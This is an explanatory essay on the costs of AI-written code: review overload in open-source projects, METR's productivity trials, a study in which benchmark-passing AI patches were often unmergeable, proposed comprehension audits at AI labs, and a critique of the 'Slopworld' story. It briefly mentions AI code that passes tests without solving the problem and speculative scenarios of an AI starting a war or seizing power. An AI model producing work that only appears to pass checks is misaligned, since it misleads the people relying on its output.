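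Submissions can quickly outgrow a project's capacity to review them. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes this happening at Apache DataFusion, open-source software for querying data that Lamb helps maintain. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened twelve in under three hours. Some accounts had submitted more than 500 across GitHub, and Lamb doubts that anyone had paid much attention to so many.

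Lamb complains more about correct code that solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has, than about broken code. In one case, various people submitted patches for queries that DataFusion couldn't handle. Each patch handled a special case and introduced new bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting such patches and began work on a general solution. Lamb acknowledges that programmers without AI make the same kinds of mistakes.

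DataFusion responded by limiting contributors without write access, who cannot change the official version directly, to three open pull requests at a time. GitHub had introduced a setting for such limits in June 2026. Projects can exempt people they trust, and unfinished drafts don't count. Pull requests by an AI agent count towards the limit of the user who runs it, as GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains. By August, GitHub had extended the setting so that an organisation could apply it to all its repositories at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

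Lamb finds that the limit makes contributors choose their most important changes and explain the choice, which helps him decide what to review. But when he wrote about it in December, the number of open pull requests was still rising. The limit applies to each account, so 167 accounts with three pull requests each can fill a queue of 500. The queue might have grown faster without the limit, but no comparison shows by how much.

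Another of the project's changes had a clearer effect. The automatic tests for each pull request used to run on computing capacity that DataFusion shares with other projects, and on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved the tests to the contributors' own GitHub allowance, and the wait on the project's side fell to minutes. Computing is easy to shift to contributors in this way, but the maintainers still have to judge for themselves whether a change makes sense.

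Reviewers can ask the author to make a pull request easier to judge. One pull request went from more than 1,200 lines of changes to 191 before DataFusion merged it, and the shorter version showed much more clearly what it changed. Asking for revisions still takes reviewers' time, and it only works if the author is willing to revise. DataFusion now closes pull requests sooner when their authors don't respond or only pass on an agent's replies.

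### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

Baltes and colleagues interpret the burden on reviewers as a tragedy of the commons. In the usual example, a herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all of its milk, while every herder bears part of the damage to the grass, so each has a reason to keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is largely the attention of people who can judge code. A contributor may gain a fix they need, a reward for reporting a bug or a more impressive public profile, but maintainers have to spend time reviewing the submission, which delays other people's work.

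The idea explains how the problem can arise without bad intentions. Lamb believes that most of the people who flood his project mean well. Telling an AI tool to find and fix bugs in open-source projects sounds helpful, and it does little damage unless many people do it at once.

Baltes and colleagues base this interpretation on 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, found by searching for the exact phrase "AI slop". People who use that phrase have usually already decided that the work is bad. The search missed criticism worded differently, as well as neutral and positive accounts, and the researchers removed one thread because it dealt with successful uses of AI. They acknowledge this bias and don't claim that their counts apply to developers in general. The posts are good evidence of how the burden arises, for example in a team where six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day, but they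 can't show how common such teams are or whether the time AI saves elsewhere outweighs the burden.

The pasture analogy is also limited, because a pasture is ruined only if nobody can keep the herders out, and maintainers can refuse pull requests. Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off. Either setting blocks all patches from strangers, including the useful ones. Low-quality submissions can also decline without such restrictions. The maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl, for example, had stopped receiving worthless AI-written security reports by April 2026. For most projects, the difficulty is telling which strangers' contributions are worth reviewing.

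### When effort stops being a signal

Maintainers used to judge a contributor's commitment partly by the work a pull request required. A newcomer to DataFusion had to learn the program, the language it is written in and the project's procedures. Lamb writes that this effort was evidence of commitment, and that he gave it a careful review in return. An AI tool can now produce a similar pull request from a short instruction, so maintainers can no longer judge commitment this way.

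Tests don't replace the lost information. Rahman and colleagues asked the practitioners they surveyed how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed all automatic tests. About 52% were likely to accept a refactoring (a reorganisation of code that doesn't change what it does) without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 20% if AI had. The questions differed slightly in wording and always came in the same order, so the true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller. Still, reviewers seem to rely on the author having understood things that the tests don't cover.

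They are now looking for other signs of that understanding. In the survey, 82% gave great weight to a newcomer's professional response to feedback and 81% to evidence of testing, but only 23% to an active GitHub profile. When respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-generated code without much thought, the most common reaction was to ask for proof of understanding before reviewing it. Few favoured closing such submissions outright. Many said they didn't mind the use of AI, provided that the person had checked the result and would take responsibility for it.

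A reviewer has to spend time on a pull request before seeing these signs, because they depend on how its author responds. They may also lose their value. Rahman and colleagues reason that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change. Yet Lamb often receives what look like unedited AI replies to his comments within minutes. If these replies improve, a polite and accurate answer will be no better evidence that the author understands the change than a polished description is now.

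A maintainer can save reading time by first checking who sent a pull request. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb says he will give priority to people who use the software, to previous contributors and to pull requests that other contributors have approved. He will also favour GitHub accounts that are more than a year old and have a reasonable history. He used to put newcomers first because the project needed programmers, but he says their submissions now take so much time that longstanding contributors often wait weeks for a review.

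Maintainers who can't review every pull request may be tempted to review only those from known contributors. Suppose a hypothetical project receives 100 pull requests a week and can review 20. Known contributors send 20, of which 16 are worth merging, and newcomers send 80, of which eight are. If the maintainers choose 20 at random, they will find about five useful changes. If they review only those from known contributors, they will find 16. But they will also turn away eight useful changes unread, and the newcomers who sent them won't build the track record they need to join the favoured group. As known contributors leave, the project will have fewer people to replace them.

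Lamb acknowledges this problem and trusts that motivated newcomers will find a way in. He also thinks they have less to lose now, since AI tools teach programming better than an overworked maintainer can. That may be true of programming in general, but it is less convincing for knowledge of a particular project, which future maintainers need.

There is some early evidence of the effect on newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues found that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than expected without AI-generated contributions. Maintainers may have become stricter, or the submissions may have become worse. The immediate loss of code is probably small, since casual contributors accounted for almost half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but less than 2% of the changes in an older study that Rahman and colleagues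 also cite.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that over two thirds of AI-assisted pull requests in the open-source projects it studied came from people with no previous ownership of the code, but contributors with less ownership got faster approval and lighter reviews than core members. Perhaps outsiders proposed simpler changes. The study appeared in January 2026, before GitHub introduced its limits and DataFusion's queue grew so long, so it may describe a time when maintainers still had time to be welcoming.

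### Which of the two an AI laboratory resembles

An AI laboratory resembles the company that He and colleagues studied more than it resembles DataFusion, because it is an employer that benefits from what its staff produce and pays for the time they spend reviewing. It can hire reviewers, require authors to check their work and limit how much its agents submit. A laboratory that makes its own AI tools has little reason to ration them. The company is therefore the better starting point for a forecast. AI raised output per developer there by perhaps half, while the amount each human reviewer read carefully hardly changed. Newer models may produce larger gains and need less supervision.

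Even when authors and reviewers share an employer, it may not count the work of reviewing. The company in the study measured merged pull requests, which credit the author and not the reviewer. In interviews by Newman and colleagues, one developer spoke of having to merge three pull requests a week, and others said that managers left reviewing out of their expectations. Such rules give employees much the same incentive as the strangers who submit code to DataFusion. A laboratory that judged its researchers by the amount of code they merged could create a small tragedy of the commons, with researchers overusing the time their colleagues have for review.

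Laboratories may also lose some of the advantage of knowing who wrote a change. Reviewers in a company used to read a careful colleague's code less closely than a beginner's. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's work would get, because nobody knows how closely the colleague checked the AI's output. As agents write more code without supervision, a laboratory's reviewers will more often be in Lamb's position, reading polished work without being able to tell whether anyone has thought about it. They can ask the colleague who started the agent, but that colleague may not know.

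The revert rate would probably be less useful to a laboratory than it was to the company. When a product stops working, customers complain and the developers undo the change. A fault in an experiment's code may instead produce a believable number, so nobody realizes the change should be reverted.

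## Misplaced trust in AI work

Faulty AI work does most of its harm when people rely on it. A programmer may believe that AI saves more time than it does, a team may assume a result is right because it passed a test, and a reviewer may approve a change without understanding it. These errors need different remedies. Timing the work would show the programmer how much time AI saves, but it wouldn't reveal a bug that the tests miss, and better tests wouldn't help a reviewer understand the code.

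### Feeling faster while working slower

The best-known evidence on speed is a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

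The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic models that were among the best in early 2025. Because they defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not seem more productive with AI just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, as could happen in a study that counts merged pull requests.

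Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers could generally tell a long task from a short one, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made. Nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer who finishes in 71 minutes with AI doesn't find out that it would have taken 60 by hand. Some participants also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker.

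Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Their expertise made it harder for AI to save time, because they could do the work quickly by hand and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew more about, although the trial was too small to provide more than weak evidence of such differences.

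The trial is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with current tools. Becker and colleagues expected better models to speed up the same kind of work, and they warned that AI might already help a lot with new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between how fast programmers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked matters more in the long run, because it casts doubt on productivity figures that come from asking people.

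### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten programmers returned from the first trial, and 47 new ones joined. METR's February update (METR, 2026) reports that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

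The trial ran into trouble because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Some were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI.

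A made-up example shows how this distorts the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI would speed up, only six tasks enter the trial, and the measured saving is about 8%.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound, and believes that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This reasoning assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. Programmers who refuse to work without AI may expect a large benefit without getting one, and the participants in the first trial had expected one too. But programmers are less likely to misjudge the benefit when a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without it than when it takes 48 minutes with AI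 and an hour without it.

AI agents also make it harder to measure how long a task took. If a programmer starts an agent and works on something else for an hour while it runs, it isn't obvious whether that hour counts toward the task. METR is considering other study designs, such as shorter and better-paid experiments or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

For a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, how much AI changed the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and, depending on how the question was worded, between 1.4 and 2 for value. The two can differ because people also use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

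In the 2025 trial, tasks with AI took about 1.5 times as long as the programmers believed. If the people in the survey made the same error, the threefold speed-up they reported would really be twofold, so people could greatly overestimate AI and still gain a lot from it. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size.

The answers may also be unreliable because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for its findings, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may be harder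 for AI to help with.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. That is consistent with a substantial benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence. Nobody had to give up any pay, and people may value a tool because it makes work more pleasant, even if it doesn't make them faster.

### When passing the tests is not enough

Programmers and AI companies often judge AI-written code by whether it passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model scores a point for each problem where its solution passes the tests.

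For a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models as if they were real submissions. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. Even after METR corrected for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, roughly half of the pull requests that passed would not have been merged.

METR based the correction on 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers, who didn't know which pull requests came from people, accepted only 68% of these human-written changes. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model's acceptance rate of 34% would become 50%. After this correction, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

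Some of the rejected code worked but was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other pull requests passed the tests but didn't solve the problem or broke another part of the program. The difference matters for trust because a team can choose to accept untidy code but doesn't know about a bug its tests missed. Code from the more recent Anthropic models had fewer serious faults, and more of the remaining complaints were about code quality.

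The maintainers also looked at 31 pull requests, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution. The tests were therefore much more reliable when they rejected code than when they accepted it.

The main objection to METR's study is that the models had no chance to revise their work. Human programmers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments on it, and the human changes in the comparison had already been through that process. METR agrees, and says better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. It doesn't claim that the models couldn't write code that maintainers would accept.

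This objection makes the study a weaker measure of AI models' ability, but the study still gives reason not to rely on tests alone. If a model's code needs review comments before it is acceptable, someone has to read the code and write them, which is the work that passing the tests was supposed to save. The model might still save time overall if one short round of comments is enough, but the study didn't measure this.

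The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks during the review, which may have made them more cautious, but they were also asked to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the AI's work to pass. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the share of unacceptable work may well be lower now. The maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to rise about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

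The study helps explain why the 2025 trial surprised so many experts. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems on their own, which made a slowdown seem unlikely. The slowdown is easier to understand if many of those solutions still needed work before a maintainer would accept them. A forecaster who takes a benchmark score of 60% to mean that AI can do 60% of this work will make the same mistake.

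### Approving what nobody has understood

Human review should catch what the tests miss, but a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it. At the company that set out to double its output, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for signs of the same problem in 2,135 public repositories where companies and research groups develop AI.

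The researchers compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as AI-written if an AI tool had left a trace, such as a note in the record of the change. By the end, 17% of pull requests had such a trace, but many tools leave none, so the true share is higher. They looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

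| Merged pull requests | January to March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person, no trace of AI | 77% | 79% |
| Reviewed by another person, trace of AI | (no traces found) | 71% |
| Reviewed by another person, high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, no trace of AI | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, trace of AI | (no traces found) | 1.4 |

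When Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of pull requests, they find that people review AI-written changes less often than other changes. When they weight by the number of active core contributors instead, the review rate in June 2026 is 78% for both. The gap therefore probably comes from a few repositories that merge a lot of AI-written code and review little of it, while a typical contributor works in a project where both kinds are reviewed about equally often.

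The fall in human review for high-volume accounts is also smaller than it looks. In repositories active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues don't know how much of this work was AI-written, because they identified the accounts only by volume.

The drop in comments relative to the amount of code is the clearest change, and it affected code with and without traces of AI. Much of it happened because pull requests got larger. The average reviewed pull request without a trace of AI grew from about 370 changed lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026. The monthly figures imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter over the same period, from about 1.45 to 1.1.

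A lack of comments doesn't prove that people don't understand the work. Reviewers may read carefully and find nothing wrong, or AI tools may already have fixed the small faults that people used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and treat such figures only as a hint about where to look more closely. They propose asking people directly to find out whether they understand their work.

In the proposed comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering at an AI laboratory, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice and ask them to explain it without help from AI. For each important part of the design, code and process, at least one person has to know the answer well. Nobody has to explain why the resulting AI model behaves as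 it does, since researchers in general don't know that.

If the team fails, the laboratory has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the department would lose its permission to release anything. The proposal rules out punishing individuals, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

A fictional example in the paper shows the kind of error an audit might find. A team has built a program that tries many ways of training a model and passes the best version on to other teams. AI wrote about 70% of the code, every test passed, and a colleague reviewed every pull request. The team leader tells the auditors that the program ignores training runs that stop early. But the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen as the best, and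 nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened.

The proposal relies on sampling, because auditors can't question everyone about everything. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The paper estimates that a pilot with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and laboratory staff about 150, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access.

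No laboratory has tried such an audit yet. A first pilot might be hard to interpret, because if every team passed, Bodkin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for access or income might hesitate to fail it. A team can also understand its work and still make mistakes. In a second fictional example, an engineer discards an odd test result without a good reason, but the team passes because it knows what it did and can discuss the weakness. The auditors would recommend more care but wouldn't stop the release.

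The concern behind the proposal is realistic. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also point out that Anthropic's definition of when its model Claude "leads" a piece of research requires a person to supervise the work and approve the result, but not to understand it. One researcher's remark can't show how many researchers work this way, and a researcher may understand an experiment without reading every line of its code. An audit would test whether researchers understand their experiments.

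### The Slopworld argument

If enough people trust AI too much, the damage could spread well beyond software. "Slopworld", a short story with a commentary by its author, imagines a company called Vastum that buys an architecture firm, fires almost all the architects and sells buildings that customers design by talking to a chatbot. A property developer buys one because he likes the pictures and the price, and his tenants get mould, overheated rooms and an entrance that wheelchair users can't reach. Other industries do the same, until hardly anyone is left who can repair the mistakes. Eventually, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

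Without the plot, the argument that overconfidence leads to stagnation has five premises.

1. AI becomes good enough to impress people outside a field, but not good enough to replace its experts.
2. Managers and customers can't see the difference, so they replace the experts anyway.
3. The people who make that decision profit from it, while others bear the cost of the bad work.
4. As fewer experts find work and fewer people train to become experts, society gets worse at noticing and repairing mistakes, and AI has less good work to learn from.
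5. Voters, regulators, competitors and the press fail to stop the decline.

METR's findings give some support to the second premise. Experienced programmers misjudged how much AI helped them, and code that passed its tests was often unacceptable. But the programmers misjudged a difference of minutes, and the maintainers noticed the bad code when they looked. Neither finding comes close to showing that companies would keep replacing experts for years while their products visibly got worse.

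The commentary supports the third premise with the case of a freelance translator. Her client increasingly sends her machine translations to correct and pays the lower rate for proofreading, although correcting them takes her nearly as long as translating. The client saves money because some of her work goes unpaid. This is one person's experience, but her position resembles that of an open-source maintainer who has to review a stranger's AI-written patch.

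The fifth premise is the weakest. If Vastum's buildings are so bad, a rival that keeps its architects should be able to win customers. In the story, this doesn't happen because investors cover Vastum's losses and a housing shortage leaves tenants little choice. The story also depends on technology companies controlling most of the media and on politicians having a financial interest in those companies. The author doubts that power will become so concentrated. Many people already distrust technology companies, and the author expects a decline on this scale to cause a backlash and strict regulation long before it is complete.

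The first premise looks weaker than it did when the author wrote the story and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models. AI has improved a great deal since, and in some fields the expert's advantage has shrunk. The commentary's answer is that the danger remains as long as people's trust in AI grows faster than its ability. That is a reasonable point, but it changes the argument, because the outcome then depends on whether people's trust stays in line with what AI can and can't do, rather than on AI being mediocre.

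The author considers the scenario very unlikely, but more likely than stories in which a superhuman AI seizes power, because the AI involved can be much less capable. Even a well-meaning AI could cause it by being incompetent. The nuclear war at the end requires further mistakes and isn't needed for the argument about stagnation.

A smaller version could happen inside an AI laboratory without any political upheaval. Researchers who no longer understood their own experiments might draw wrong conclusions, and each wrong conclusion would make the next experiment less useful. But a laboratory has better reasons to notice the problem than Vastum's customers had, because it constantly compares its models with its competitors' and loses money if its own stop improving.

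### Whether users learn when to trust AI

A common reply to such worries is that people learn from experience. Someone who has spent an afternoon repairing bad AI code will be more careful the next time, and someone who keeps getting good results can safely check less. If so, misplaced trust would be a problem only in the first few months with a new tool.

Some evidence suggests that programmers don't trust AI code blindly. Even in early 2025, those in the trial by Becker and colleagues rejected more than half of what the AI suggested. Unreviewed agent pull requests on GitHub also fell between mid-2025 and early 2026. In The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), a developer named Anthony describes using different models for different jobs and advises setting firm limits on the time spent with them. Such a limit makes sense even for someone who can't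 predict when AI will fail, because it caps the time lost when it does.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tested whether programmers can predict where AI will help. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This supports METR's view that AI would have helped more on the tasks people withheld from the trial. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and gives no margin of error. The result also suggests that programmers were better at predicting where AI would help than how much, since 12% is a modest saving on tasks where they had expected a large one.

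Programmers seem slow to learn how AI affects their speed. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over a programmer's first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Perhaps learning takes more than 50 hours. The ten programmers who returned for the second trial probably worked faster with AI, but they had newer tools as well as more experience, so it is unclear from their results which made the difference.

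People learn fastest when they find out soon and clearly that they were wrong. A programmer whose code crashes learns of the mistake within seconds. A programmer who spends 71 minutes with AI on a task that would have taken 60 without it gets no such signal, and neither does a reviewer who approves a harmless-looking change that nobody ever questions. To find out, the programmer would have to time some work with and without AI, and the reviewer would need someone to ask them to explain what they approved. METR's staff, who gave the most cautious answers in its survey, may have learned from a measurement what their own experience hadn't taught them.

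New models also make old lessons unreliable. A programmer who concluded in early 2025 that AI wasn't worth using on familiar code may have been too cautious a year later. Someone who has learned to recognise one model's typical mistakes may miss those of its successor.

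## Faults found later and software nobody uses

A change can pass review and still take more time than it saved. Suppose an online shop's new checkout code fails only when two customers buy the last item at the same moment. The tests pass, and the fault shows up months later on the busiest day of the year. At worst it takes the shop offline, and engineers drop their other work to find out why.

Code that works can also cause problems later. An AI tool asked for a discount rule may write a new one because it missed the one already in the program. If a developer updates only one copy when the discount changes, customers see different prices on different pages. Other code is so convoluted that developers avoid changing it and build around it instead, which makes the program even harder to follow.

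Few of these problems show up as reverts, so the steady revert rate at the company that set out to double its output doesn't rule them out. Most companies would struggle to notice them. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 practitioners from 38 countries between May and November 2025. Respondents generally believed that AI had improved productivity and quality, but most of their organisations had no objective measure of either.

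### How technical debt turns a gain into a loss

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time at first but make later changes slower or riskier.

Suppose a team builds one feature a month, and each takes 100 hours by hand. With AI the first feature takes 70 hours, but the AI-written code in each feature adds five hours to every later one. The second feature takes 75 hours and the third 80, so after three months the team has saved 25% of its time. The seventh takes 100 hours, the same as by hand, and by then the team has saved 105 hours. From the eighth on, each feature takes longer than it would by hand, and after 13 features the team has saved no time overall.

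Giving up AI wouldn't solve the problem. If the team went back to writing code by hand after the seventh feature, the eighth would take 135 hours, because the old code would still slow them down.

Technical debt can still be worth taking on. If the team throws the program away after three features, it keeps the 75 hours it saved. If ten hours of tidying after each feature prevents the later delays, every feature takes 80 hours and the gain lasts. Some people expect better models to make such tidying quick. The example also assumes that code written by hand creates no debt, but human programmers create some too, so only the additional debt counts against AI.

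### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 806 GitHub repositories that adopted the code editor Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. It compared these repositories with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor but had similar recent activity and the same main programming language. It followed both groups until August 2025 and used difference-in-differences, the method described earlier for the company study.

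Adopters of Cursor made 55% more commits (saved bundles of changes) in the first month than they would have without it, and 14.5% more in the second. At the peak, they added nearly four times as many lines of code as expected. After two months, neither measure was clearly higher than it would have been without Cursor.

The effects on the code itself lasted. He and colleagues scanned the code with SonarQube, a program that flags likely problems. It produced 30% more warnings for the adopters' code, and its score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. Duplicated code rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

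The study's estimates suggest that technical debt was only part of the reason the gain disappeared. They imply that a project whose complexity doubles adds about 39% fewer lines the following month. (The paper's text gives 64.5%, which is the increase needed to undo a 39% fall.) At that rate, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22%. With complexity held fixed, Cursor nearly tripled the lines added, so complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300% to cancel the gain.

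He and colleagues also think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. Projects kept producing code faster in months when their developers were still editing their Cursor settings. Those may just have been busy months, but the finding makes it more likely that the gain faded partly because people stopped using Cursor.

Most of the additional warnings came from having more code. Once the researchers accounted for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, although complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. A larger program needs more maintenance whoever writes it, but that can be worthwhile if the additional code is useful.

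These results come mostly from small projects, since half the repositories had three contributors or fewer. They also cover an early period for coding agents, as Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025. A company with compulsory reviews and a testing team might catch more of the technical debt before it builds up. He et al. suggest setting aside time to clean up code whenever its complexity passes a limit, and requiring more tests as the codebase grows, but they did not test whether either measure works.

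### Can other developers change AI-assisted code?

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for someone else to work on. Developers first added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. The study then randomly assigned 75 other developers to extend one of the resulting versions without AI. Almost all the participants were professionals.

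The second group took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended code didn't clearly differ. In the first step, the developers who used AI finished about 31% sooner, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers gave AI to people who liked working with it.

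The experiment could have missed a modest penalty. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 developers for the second step but had 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Many participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on people's estimates of how long they had worked. The researchers also excluded any version that failed its tests, so nobody had to build on code that plainly didn't work.

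The experiment and the Cursor study don't conflict, because Borg and colleagues compared different versions of one feature, while He and colleagues followed whole projects as code piled up. The most comparable result from the Cursor projects is the 9% higher complexity after accounting for size. By the study's estimates, that increase would reduce the lines a project adds by about 6%, which is far too little for an experiment with 75 people to detect. The experiment would also have missed the five hours per feature that eventually cancel the imaginary team's gain.

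AI-assisted code may therefore be about as easy to change as other code of the same length, while projects that use AI become harder to work on because they accumulate more code. The experiment gave a hint of this, as four people who used AI added more than 2,000 lines each and nobody without AI added more than 660. But longer code isn't necessarily worse. The two longest contributions also had the highest quality scores, and about 90% of the longest one was comments, tests and a ready-made library.

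Borg and colleagues ran the experiment between October 2024 and January 2025. Most participants with AI used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether developers who let an agent write everything leave behind code that they can't explain to the next person.

### Much more code, slightly more software

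Sound code is of little use if it never reaches anyone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the stages from writing lines of code to publishing a release (a numbered version of a program). They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving any public trace.

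The study covers the autocomplete of 2022, which suggested code as people typed, and agents that developers adopted between February and December 2025. Most of these developers started when the newest models were ones such as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out only in the last weeks of that period. The table shows the increase in weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

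| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working under a developer's supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues combine these effects, add the commits of agents that work without supervision, and find that total commits rise by 180% and releases by about 30%. Using commits to measure progress would therefore overstate the increase in releases by a factor of about six.

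The figure for releases is the less certain of the two. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool. People may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run, although Docker's effects were much smaller than AI's at every stage. Releases also vary in content, and a project with monthly releases may put twice as much into each one without publishing more often.

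Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether more software reached the public. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's app store for Android phones recovered modestly from a decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

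Total use of new software did not rise. The researchers added up how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months, counting downloads for Android and Chrome and user ratings for Apple. The totals for Apple and Android stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025, and the total for Chrome continued to decline.

### Waste, bottlenecks or delay

Demirer and colleagues mainly blame bottlenecks after coding for the small rise in releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. If output at one stage grows to G times its old level and the human work at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

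(0.75 / G³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code to 3.28 times its old level. For that increase, the formula predicts that developers will change 1.54 times as many files, and they actually changed 1.51 times as many. The predicted figure can't exceed 1.59, however much the number of lines grows. After the five stages that follow writing code, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

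The results for agents fit this explanation, because agents also help with the later stages. Agents increased pull requests by far more than the formula predicts from the additional code alone. If tools take over more of the reviewing and packaging, the number of releases could grow faster.

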